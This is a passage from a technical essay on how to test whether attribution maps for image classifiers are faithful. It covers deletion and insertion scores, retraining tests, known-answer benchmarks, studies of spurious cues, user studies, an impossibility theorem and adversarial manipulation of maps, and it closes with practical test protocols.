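For the four-cell cat, each order of removal gives five cat scores, from the intact image to the empty one. The deletion score is the area under the line through these scores, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. In this example, insertion also fills missing cells with zeros.

| Order of cells | Cat score during deletion | Deletion area | Insertion area |
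|---|---|---|---|
| 3-1-2-4 (fur first) | 3, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1.375 | 2.125 |
| 1-2-3-4 (ears first) | 3, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1.375 | 2.125 |
| 1-3-2-4 (ear, fur, ear) | 3, 3, 2, 0, 0 | 1.625 | 2.375 |
| Average of all orders | 3, 2.75, 2.17, 1.25, 0 | 1.917 | 1.917 |

The orders 3-1-2-4 and 1-2-3-4 differ on whether the fur or the ears matter most, yet they have the same insertion score and the same deletion score. The order with the best insertion area is worse on deletion because sufficient and necessary evidence differ when the ears are redundant, as in the preservation and deletion games, not because either score is flawed.

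Ties add another arbitrary choice, so two programs could give the same map different scores. The Integrated Gradients map is (1, 1, 1, 0), and its deletion area is 1.375 or 1.625 depending on how the software orders the three equal cells. For the gradient map (0, 0, 1, 0), the area is 1.375 if the ears come before the snout and 1.875 if they don't. The scores also depend only on the order of the attributions, not their size, so (100, 2, 1, 0) and (4, 3, 2, 1) get the same score.

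Methods that already search by removal have an advantage in this test. RISE and the deletion score both average the model's output over images with black areas, so a RISE map comes close to measuring what the test measures. Schinagl and colleagues' AHA trains on the two scores directly. A gradient map reflects the effect of tiny changes instead, so a poor deletion score doesn't mean that the gradient is wrong.

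The advantage is not automatic, though. Occlusion also works by removal, yet it came last in all four columns of Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison. It removes one square at a time, which gives little information about what happens after the first few squares are gone, and most of the curve comes after that point. Using the same fill in the method and the test can also help, as when blur baselines did well in tests that removed pixels by blurring. A fairer comparison uses a fill that none of the methods used to make their maps.

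### The breast MRI study

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, varied the test while keeping the network fixed. Their classifier sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. It is a vision transformer that reads each scan slice by slice, and it was right on 57% of 116 test scans. They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the pixels with very dark, very bright or minimum-intensity values, and the fourth, attention masking, blocked the patches inside the transformer so that no fill was necessary. Lower deletion areas are better:

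| Ranking of patches | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

With a black fill, the best method beats a random ranking by 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176. The margin is probably so small with the black fill because the black value lies outside the range of any test scan, so almost any removal ruins the prediction. A three-class network that ignored its input would average about 0.333, and every score in the black column is close to that. An evaluator who used only the black fill might conclude that no method works.

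Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout took the first two places under all four fills, with overlapping confidence intervals each time. The fill had much more effect on how clearly the good methods outperformed chance than on which methods were good. These results support a weaker claim than Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill.

The length of the curve had a similar effect. With attention masking, the two leaders tied at 0.336 over the whole curve. Over the first 30% of removals, rollout led with 0.110 against 0.117, though the intervals again overlapped. The early part is more relevant to someone who will look only at the brightest region.

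The study also tests how much the methods' results depend on class information. Plain attention maps are the same for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues averaged the other methods' maps over the three classes to make them comparable. Averaging raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random 0.512 and worse than plain last-layer attention at 0.407. Grad-CAM's lead over attention maps in the ordinary comparison therefore came from the class gradient. This supports using Grad-CAM to explain one class, but is weak evidence that it gives a better general map of which parts of an image the network uses.

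### When random order wins

In the plant-disease study, Mandal and colleagues scored Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each position separately. They replaced removed pixels with blur and averaged the curves over 200 test images. Two of the researchers, Ahmed and Syfullah, had run the same tests on hand signs a month earlier.

| Ranking of pixels | Plants, deletion | Plants, insertion | Hand signs, deletion | Hand signs, insertion |
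|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.225 | 0.902 | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 | 0.110 | 0.774 |

On hand signs, removing the pixels that either map ranked highest destroyed the prediction clearly faster than removing pixels at random. On plants, random removal was faster. Mandal and colleagues explain that a diseased leaf fills most of the frame and has symptoms all over, so blurring one compact region leaves plenty of evidence elsewhere. The hand-sign result supports this, since the evidence there is confined to a small area. The random orders had almost the same deletion area in both studies, and the difference came from the maps.

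There is probably a second cause. A random order blurs single pixels scattered over the whole image, which adds fine speckle, while a Grad-CAM order blurs one smooth region. The same paper shows that speckle reduces the plant network's accuracy much more than blur does. Accuracy stayed above 90% at the fourth of five levels of blur, but random noise cut it to 67% at the third level and 20% at the fifth. The random control may have outperformed the map because it added speckle. A control that removes random blobs of the same size as those in the map would test this, but neither study used one.

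Mandal and colleagues treat insertion as the more informative score for these images, and the paper's abstract reports that predictions depend on diseased regions. Insertion favours the maps by only 0.03, since a random order already reaches 0.902. Choosing the more favourable score after seeing both results also weakens the claim. The maps failed the deletion test, which would not be apparent from the insertion scores alone.

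### Retraining after removal

A drop in the output may come from the missing evidence or from the odd appearance of the damaged image. ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed, addresses this by letting a new network get used to the damage:

1. Make maps for all the training and test images.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with a constant, and repeat with larger fractions.
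3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered dataset.
4. Compare its test accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal.

If the map found the important pixels, a network trained on images without those pixels should do much worse than one trained on images with random pixels removed. Hooker and colleagues found that several popular methods were no better than a random ranking. The exceptions were versions of SmoothGrad that average the squares of the derivatives, or take their variance, over noisy copies of the image. In these versions, positive and negative derivatives don't cancel.

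Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because it tests a different network from the one that needs explaining. Suppose every cat in a dataset is (1, 1, 1, 0), every dog is (0, 0, 1, 1), and the classifier looks only at the ears, which are the first two cells. A faithful map marks those two cells. Setting them to zero gives (0, 0, 1, 0) for cats and (0, 0, 1, 1) for dogs, and a new network reaches 100% accuracy by using the snout. The faithful map fails the test because the snout also distinguishes cats from dogs, even though the original classifier never used it. Like Shah and colleagues' DiffROAR, the test shows which pixels are useful for the task.

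Both of Phang and colleagues' masking models passed ROAR, with accuracy falling steeply as more pixels were removed, even though the one trained against a changing pool of classifiers is a doubtful guide to any particular classifier. Both also passed the weight test, which isn't surprising because they take the classifier's activations as input, and those activations become random when the weights are randomised.

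The outline of the removed area can also reveal the class. Suppose a map marks the ears on cats and the snout on dogs, and these are the only evidence of the class. If the fill is 0, both animals become (0, 0, 1, 0), the new network's accuracy falls to chance, and the map passes. If the fill is grey, cats become (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and dogs become (0, 0, 1, 0.5). The same map then fails, because the position of the grey cells identifies the animal and accuracy stays at 100%.

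ROAD (remove and debias) is designed to hide this outline by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. It also skips the retraining. Poolpol and colleagues describe it as an answer to the finding that a fixed fill can confound the results. ROAD takes far less computation than ROAR because it needs only forward passes, whereas testing eight methods at five removal levels with ROAR means training 40 networks, before any repeats. Averaging neighbours works well for scattered pixels, but it turns a large hole into a smooth patch that may be as unusual an input for the network as a grey one. It can also continue a plain colour across the hole, which restores evidence if the classifier relies on colour.

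### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by building images in which they know what matters. CLEVR-XAI uses computer-drawn scenes of simple objects and a network that answers questions about them. If a question concerns the colour of one object, the map should highlight that object. Tests of ten methods on this benchmark led to some conclusions that contradicted those of earlier comparisons.

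The two main measures in CLEVR-XAI disagree in the four-cell example if the correct region for the cat score is the ears and the fur. The first measure is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the correct region. The gradient map, (0, 0, 1, 0), gets 100%, although it misses both ears. RISE's map, (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.0), gets 79%, although it ranks all three correct cells above the snout. The second measure takes as many top-ranked pixels as the correct region contains and calculates the share that lie inside it. RISE gets 100%, and the gradient map's result depends on how the software breaks the tie between the ears and the snout. A method's rank in such a benchmark can therefore depend on the measure, even when the correct region is known.

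FunnyBirds, a 2023 benchmark by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, uses drawn birds made of separate parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. The program can redraw a bird without its beak, leaving no hole to fill. The change in the network's output then shows how much the beak mattered, and a good map should give the beak a corresponding share. Because the test measures the effect on the network itself, it answers the objection to known regions, that a network may not use what its designers intended. Redrawing is still only one way to represent a missing part, and if the beak and the tail are redundant, removing one at a time will hide the importance of both, as with the ears.

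A method that does well on drawn scenes may also do worse on photographs, where textures and backgrounds are more complicated. Known-answer tests are most convincing when they use the same kind of images as the real classifier. Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of photographs come close to this, and anyone with a dataset can make similar pairs.

### The pointing game

The pointing game is simpler. It checks whether the highest point of the map lies inside a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object:

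accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

The final score is the average over all object categories. On PASCAL VOC 2007 with VGG16, RISE scored 87.3%, while the best of four methods that use the network's internals scored 80.0%. With ResNet50, CAM scored highest at 90.6%, and RISE scored 88.9%.

The pointing game rewards maps that agree with people. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A map that correctly marks the road scores lower than one that marks the car by mistake. An edge detector or a map that always marks the middle of the photograph could also score well on centred objects without using the network.

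The pointing game results on ResNet50 also conflict with the deletion and insertion scores. On that network, CAM and Grad-CAM give the same map apart from its scale and the ReLU. This map beat RISE in the pointing game but lost to it on both deletion and insertion. The tests used photographs from different datasets, so the comparison isn't exact, but it would be unwise to treat high pointing accuracy as evidence of faithfulness. The game suits someone who wants to find objects, or who has already shown by other means that the classifier uses them.

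### A minimal test protocol

The following steps take an afternoon for most classifiers, except step 6, which requires some training. They test a method on a particular network, and the results don't apply to other networks.

1. Before making any maps, write down the class, the output, the region size, the fill and the scores to report. Pick about 200 test images at random and include some that the classifier gets wrong.
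2. Make each map twice on the trained network, the second time from a copy of the image with noise too faint to see. If the two maps have a low rank correlation, the method is too noisy for the weight test to mean anything.
3. Randomise the whole network and make the maps again. Compare signed and absolute values, and for methods that multiply by the input, also compare the versions without the multiplier. The correlation should be far below the one in step 2. If it isn't, reject the map for explaining this network, unless the task leaves only one thing in the image to mark.
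4. Calculate deletion and insertion areas with a fill that the method did not use, and with attention masking on a vision transformer. Break ties at random and average over several runs.
5. Calculate the same areas for three controls: a random order of single pixels, a random order of blobs about as large as the bright regions in the map, and the output of an edge detector. For each image, subtract the control's area from the map's, then report the average difference with a confidence interval.
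6. Join pairs of photographs so that only one half determines the label, fine-tune a copy of the classifier on them, and count how often most of the attribution falls on the correct half. Use only pairs that the copy classifies correctly, and black out the other half to confirm that it doesn't matter.
7. Report every score, including those on which a control won. If the map beats the blobs on insertion but not on deletion, say that the region is sufficient for the prediction and that the network can manage without it.

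## What a map can and cannot show about a classifier

People often make attribution maps to find out whether a classifier relies on something it shouldn't, such as the snow behind a husky. A faithful map marks a place in one image that affects one output. The map alone doesn't establish what the classifier uses in that place, whether it uses the same thing in other images, or whether relying on it is a fault.

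### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues report a success of this kind for Grad-CAM. They fine-tuned VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures of each from a popular image search engine. The classifier did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy in the final test. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the classifier mistook several female doctors for nurses and several male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained. Test accuracy rose to 90%, and in the example pictures the new maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

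Counting the men and women in each class would have revealed the imbalance without a map. It would also have shown that a rule labeling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse is right for 85.5% of such pictures. But a count of the training data can't show whether the network learned that rule. Measuring the network's accuracy separately for male doctors, female doctors, male nurses, and female nurses would have given good evidence of whether it did, again without a map.

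The map highlighted the head rather than the clothes or the room, even in a picture of a nurse that the biased network classified correctly and that a list of errors would have left out. It could not show which property of the head affected the classification, because gender, hair length, age and facial expression all occupy the same pixels. The map was probably most useful for suggesting which properties of the dataset to count, since nobody can count them all in advance. If maps repeatedly highlight faces, for example, it makes sense to start with properties visible in a face.

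Retraining then tested the hypothesis, and the result supports it, although the added pictures may also have introduced different clothes or settings. The overall accuracies also don't show how much of the gain came from classifying more female doctors and male nurses correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each class, classifying by gender alone would score 50%. If the test set was close to that, a classifier with 82% accuracy must have used other evidence too.

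### Planted backgrounds

It is hard to tell how often maps miss a shortcut in networks trained on ordinary photographs, because nobody knows everything those networks rely on. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore created a known shortcut by putting every bird in a dataset on a sky background and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. They then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

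One study compared maps from 15 methods with a reference map that assigned all importance to the background. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), where random noise scored almost 0, Integrated Gradients scored 0.70, the plain gradient 0.62 and LIME 0.59. Two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. A second reference map weighted the background by the attributions for an image of the same background without the animal. Against this map, all 15 methods scored at least 0.78, and the two SmoothGrad variants scored 0.89 and 0.98.

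A map scores lower against the first reference if it marks only the most informative patch of sky. The second reference is partly built from attributions, which makes a high score easier to get. Still, most of the methods marked the background under both references. This was a favourable case, because the cue was large, visible and present in every picture, and the researchers knew what it was.

Other faults were harder to see, and a person who judges maps by eye would probably miss them. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, the map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the map from a network trained with the correct label (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99). Maps also did not clearly show when a network was handling unfamiliar images. A map for a picture of clothing looked similar whether the network was trained on clothing or on ImageNet photographs, although for most methods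 the pixel rankings were nearly unrelated.

### Cues that nobody suspects

A second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), covers the case where the user doesn't know which cue to look for. It used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The planted cue was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared with only one class. In the hand X-rays, that class was children before puberty.

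To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction changed to the cue's class. They counted a network as reliant if this happened in more than 85% of cases and as normal if it happened in fewer than 10% for every cue and class. This check uses no maps and tests reliance directly, but only for cues that someone has thought of.

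The table again uses SSIM to compare each map with an ideal map that marks only the cue. Every image contains the cue. The columns headed "ignores tag" show the false alarms.

| Method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, ignores tag | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, ignores tag | Hands, relies on blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
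| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they matched a map of only the tag nearly as well when the network ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag-only map better for the network that ignored the tag than for the one that relied on it. SSIM may exaggerate these false positives, because it counts two dark areas as similar and the tag-only map is dark everywhere except at the tag. Even so, a bright tag in these maps is weak evidence that the network uses it. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores for the tag in both networks, which is consistent with its tendency to reproduce sharp outlines.

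The blur was much harder to find, with scores of 0.13 to 0.35 across the three datasets. A blurred background has a location, but a viewer who sees the background lit up on the map may not think of blur. Other cues have no location. Adebayo and colleagues mention an earlier finding that a network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner, which can affect the whole image.

The study also tested images without the cue, the only ones a user might happen to look at. A small extension of the four-cell example shows why these are unlikely to help. Suppose the image had two more cells for the strokes of a hospital tag, and the classifier added this term to the cat score:

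5·max(0, x5 + x6 − 1)

When both strokes are present with the value 1, the gradient gives each 5 and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each 2.5. When both are absent, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion with a black fill all give them 0, so the map is identical to that of a classifier that never learned the tag. The dog map doesn't show the tag in either case, because the tag affects only the cat score. This is why Adebayo and colleagues advise making maps for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that the cue indicates.

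On images without the tag, maps from networks that relied on the tag and maps from normal networks had an SSIM of 0.32 to 0.42 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal this reliance. But on their own scale, 0.32 to 0.42 indicates only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. They did not compare maps from two normal networks trained from different random starting points, which might differ just as much. A user with only one network also has no second set of maps to compare.

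*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges this conclusion. It also studies unknown cues by comparing explanations from networks with and without them, and according to its title, some methods may be effective. The choice of method also matters. In an example from *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), Integrated Gradients marked both an aeroplane and the sky behind it, while a version that averages squared attributions over noisy copies marked the sky. The second method also did better in that paper's faithfulness tests on a network with a planted cue. These results support testing several methods on a planted cue before relying on one, although a method that finds a planted cue such as sky may still miss a different one, such as the scanner used to take an image.

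Software can also propose cues. ACE, a method that divides images into segments and tests them as possible concepts, isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples Adebayo and colleagues tried, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur. In earlier successes at finding shortcuts, the researchers often already knew or suspected the cue. That may be true of the doctor and nurse case too, since gender is an obvious cue to suspect in that task.

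### Whether maps help people

Even a map that marks the right place helps only if the viewer draws the right conclusion. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the classifier's predictions and one kind of map, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the classifier.

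With gradient maps and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for the normal classifier and 2 for the classifier that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the second classifier didn't mark what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected classifiers with mislabelled training data or randomised weights more firmly, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely less on predictions when the task involves a subject they know less about than dog breeds.

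The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Adebayo and colleagues warned one of two groups about possible false cues. They compared SmoothGrad with two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence functions, and with a control that showed only predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale.

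| Shown to participants | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the reliant network. The warning probably mattered so much with TCAV because the method can test a tag directly once someone names it. SmoothGrad users still rated the reliant network one point below the normal one, while participants who saw only predictions rated it the same or higher. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but a median rating of 3 on a five-point scale would not stop a faulty classifier from going into use.

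Other experiments have also found limited benefits. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study of image tasks by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, in which attribution maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. They also cite Alqaraawi and colleagues, who found that maps from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation improved people's understanding of a classifier but helped them little in predicting its output for new images. Prediction is a demanding test of understanding, because a person can find a map convincing without being able to predict the classifier's output.

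In medicine, a map can look right to an expert and still be a poor account of the model. In the 2026 breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, all the class-specific maps marked the lesion in an example of a malignant scan, but the same methods differed widely in the deletion test over the whole test set. A radiologist who checked only whether the map covered the lesion could not have told the better methods from the worse ones. Poolpol and colleagues cite earlier work in which radiologists considered attention maps useful, but such opinions are much weaker evidence than a measured improvement in diagnosis. They leave the relationship between deletion scores, clinicians' trust and clinical usefulness to future research.

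### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that if an attribution method is complete and linear, a positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the feature is irrelevant. Users often make both inferences. Completeness is the axiom behind the sum check for Integrated Gradients. Linearity here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

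One pixel is enough to see the problem. Suppose the pixel has the value 0.5, the baseline is 0, and two classifiers compute

f(x) = 2x

g(x) = min(6x, 2 − 2x)

The classifiers f and g both output 0 at the baseline, where the pixel is 0, and 1 at the image, where it is 0.5, so completeness requires the pixel's attribution to be 1 for both. But if the pixel brightens from 0.5 to 0.6, f rises to 1.2 and g falls to 0.8. A third classifier, k(x) = min(2x, 1 − 2x), outputs 0 at both 0 and 0.5, so the pixel's attribution is 0. Brightening the pixel to 0.6 still lowers the output by 0.2. By linearity, the example extends to a whole image if the score is the sum of one such function per pixel.

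Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user looks at the attributions and decides, for example, whether the output rises or falls as the pixel brightens. Because f and g have the same attributions, the user answers "falls" with the same probability p for both. The user is therefore right about f, whose output rises, with probability 1 − p, and right about g, whose output falls, with probability p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the map and tossed a weighted coin.

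The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary over an interval around its current value, with at least part of the baseline outside the interval that the user is asking about. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine almost any behaviour near the image with suitable behaviour farther away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption because they can represent functions with many straight pieces, such as g. Linear models don't meet it, and their attributions do determine the answer. A black pixel with a black baseline fails the first assumption, but its attribution is still uninformative because Integrated Gradients gives it 0 whatever the network does.

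The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but not the plain gradient. The gradient is 2 for f and −2 for g, so it distinguishes them correctly, though only for tiny changes. The theorem also doesn't apply to Occlusion, RISE and Grad-CAM, because they aren't complete in general, but they may still give the wrong answer.

The result is this strong because it measures the worst case. A test has to work for every model that fits a hypothesis, so a single pair such as f and g defeats it. Attributions from a trained network, which is not an arbitrary function, may well be informative on average. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection partly with a calculation for a family of polynomial models and partly with experiments on eight tabular and image datasets, where the methods also failed to identify the model's behaviour reliably. The user therefore has to show that a particular network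 behaves well enough for its attributions to answer the question.

Despite the theorem, Integrated Gradients can correctly account for how a score differs from a baseline, and in that sense an attribution of 1 is correct for both f and g. The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients does, doesn't make a method suitable for predicting what happens when a feature changes. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe the result as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together.

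*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes a separate claim, closer to Sarpong and Commey's description, about strongly correlated features that equally good models rank differently. If one network uses a cat's left ear and another uses the right, no single ranking of the ears can be faithful to both. A map of one trained network therefore shouldn't be used as evidence about which features matter for the task in general.

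### Asking the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model many times. For the two one-pixel classifiers, this means computing each one's output at 0.5 and at 0.6. The difference between the outputs is the exact effect of that change, and finding it requires no theory of attribution.

The same approach works on regions of a photograph. Testing each of 49 regions at ten brightness levels takes 491 forward passes, including one for the original image. That is slightly more than the 441 positions in Petsiuk and colleagues' occlusion set-up. Each region's results form a curve, which shows whether the effect reverses as the change grows.

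Directly querying a classifier with edited images also has limits. Testing ten brightness levels can miss a narrow peak in the class score between two of them, and changing one region at a time misses redundant evidence such as the cat's two ears. Brightness may be the wrong property to change, since a user who wants to know whether a classifier relies on hair length has to edit hair length. Choosing that edit raises the same problems as choosing a fill. A map can save many passes by narrowing down where to edit, but the user still has to test the edit to get the answer.

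### Altered maps with unchanged predictions

Some maps can change completely while the prediction stays the same. Sarpong and Commey describe this as a well-documented result of deliberate manipulation. Early work includes a 2019 paper by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou on the fragility of interpretations and another by Dombrowski and colleagues. Poolpol and colleagues cite Dombrowski and colleagues for the finding that imperceptible changes to an image can alter its map.

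A tiny change to an image can greatly change its gradient map. If a classifier's score contains the ripple that Srinivas and Fleuret added to a loss, 0.001·sin(10,000x), the ripple's derivative swings from 10 to about −10 when x goes from 0 to 0.0003, which is less than a tenth of one grey level. The gradients of real networks probably change less sharply, but an attacker can change all 150,528 input values of a photograph at once and choose the combination that changes the map most.

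Averaging is a partial defence. SmoothGrad's noise is much wider than the ripple, so the ripple's positive and negative derivatives cancel. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 attributes at most 0.001 to the ripple, because for a single input the attribution equals the change in the score. Training methods that keep gradients small can also reduce the effect. None of these is a complete defence, because an attacker who knows which averaged map the user will make can design the change for that map. The faint-noise comparison from the test protocol is a practical check.

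A network's owner can also manipulate its maps by changing the network. Adebayo and colleagues list several papers on such attacks, including some on LIME and SHAP. One way is to add the same function to every class score, though this function cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. A network could also learn to recognise the grey patches used in removal methods and behave differently when it sees them. An auditor should therefore choose the fill for removed regions independently of the owner and test realistic edits that the owner could not anticipate.

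These attacks matter even when no one is trying to deceive. If a change too faint to see can move a map's bright region, saving the photograph in a different file format might move it too. A map that shifts under such a change is a poor basis for claims about what the classifier uses.

### Questions and methods

The following table groups methods by the question they answer. Deng and colleagues group them by formula, which puts Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM together although they answer different questions. The third column gives the answer to each question for the four-cell cat, with zeros for missing cells.

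| Question | Suitable method | Four-cell answer | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly? | Gradient map, or SmoothGrad if it is noisy | Fur | What happens if a pixel changes a lot |
| How much of the score's difference from a baseline belongs to each part? | Integrated Gradients or Shapley values | 1 for each ear, 1 for the fur | Whether increasing a feature would raise the score |
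| Roughly where is the evidence for this class? | Grad-CAM or HiResCAM on a convolutional network, gradient attention rollout on a transformer | 2 for the ears together, 1 for the fur, given a late layer that detects each | Which property of the region matters |
| Which part is enough for the prediction? | Mask from the preservation game | One ear and the fur | Whether another part would also be enough |
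| Which part must go for the evidence to disappear? | Mask from the deletion game, with occlusion as a quick first look | Both ears and the fur | Whether a smaller removal would already change the predicted class |

A map meant to explain why the classifier chose one class over another should use the difference between their scores as the output, if the method allows it. None of the five rows shows whether a classifier relies on a feature across a dataset. Testing that requires many images and an edit that changes the feature.

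### From a map to a tested hypothesis

A hypothesis should name a feature, an edit and an expected result. "The classifier looks at faces" is too vague to test. "Giving a female doctor short hair will raise the probability of 'doctor'" could turn out to be false, and it separates the effect of hair from that of the rest of the face.

1. Make maps for about 50 images, including errors and correct predictions from each class. Write down regions that recur, and look at the original images to list the features each region contains.
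2. Turn each feature into a prediction about an edit. Write the prediction down before running the classifier on any edited image, and choose new images for the test.
3. Remove or change the feature in about 100 images. For a tag or a watermark, fill the area in two different ways. For something like hair, use a realistic edit and check by eye that nothing else has changed.
4. Make a control edit of the same size and kind elsewhere in each image. If changing the hair alters 30 predictions and changing a similar area of the background alters 28, the edit itself is probably responsible.
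5. Add the feature to images that the classifier assigns to other classes, and count how many change to the suspected class. Adebayo and colleagues' limits of 85% and 10% are useful reference points, but a feature that changes 30% of predictions can still do harm.
6. If removing the feature has little effect, look for a substitute. Remove the feature together with other parts that carry similar information, such as hair and clothing, before concluding that the classifier doesn't use it.
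7. If the hypothesis holds, count how often the feature occurs with each class in the training data. Rebalance the data, retrain, and report accuracy separately for each combination of class and feature, such as female doctors and male nurses.
8. Search for unsuspected cues without relying on maps. Compare accuracy across hospitals, cameras and groups of people, test the classifier on images from a new source, and run it on backgrounds with the objects removed, as in the sky and bamboo test.
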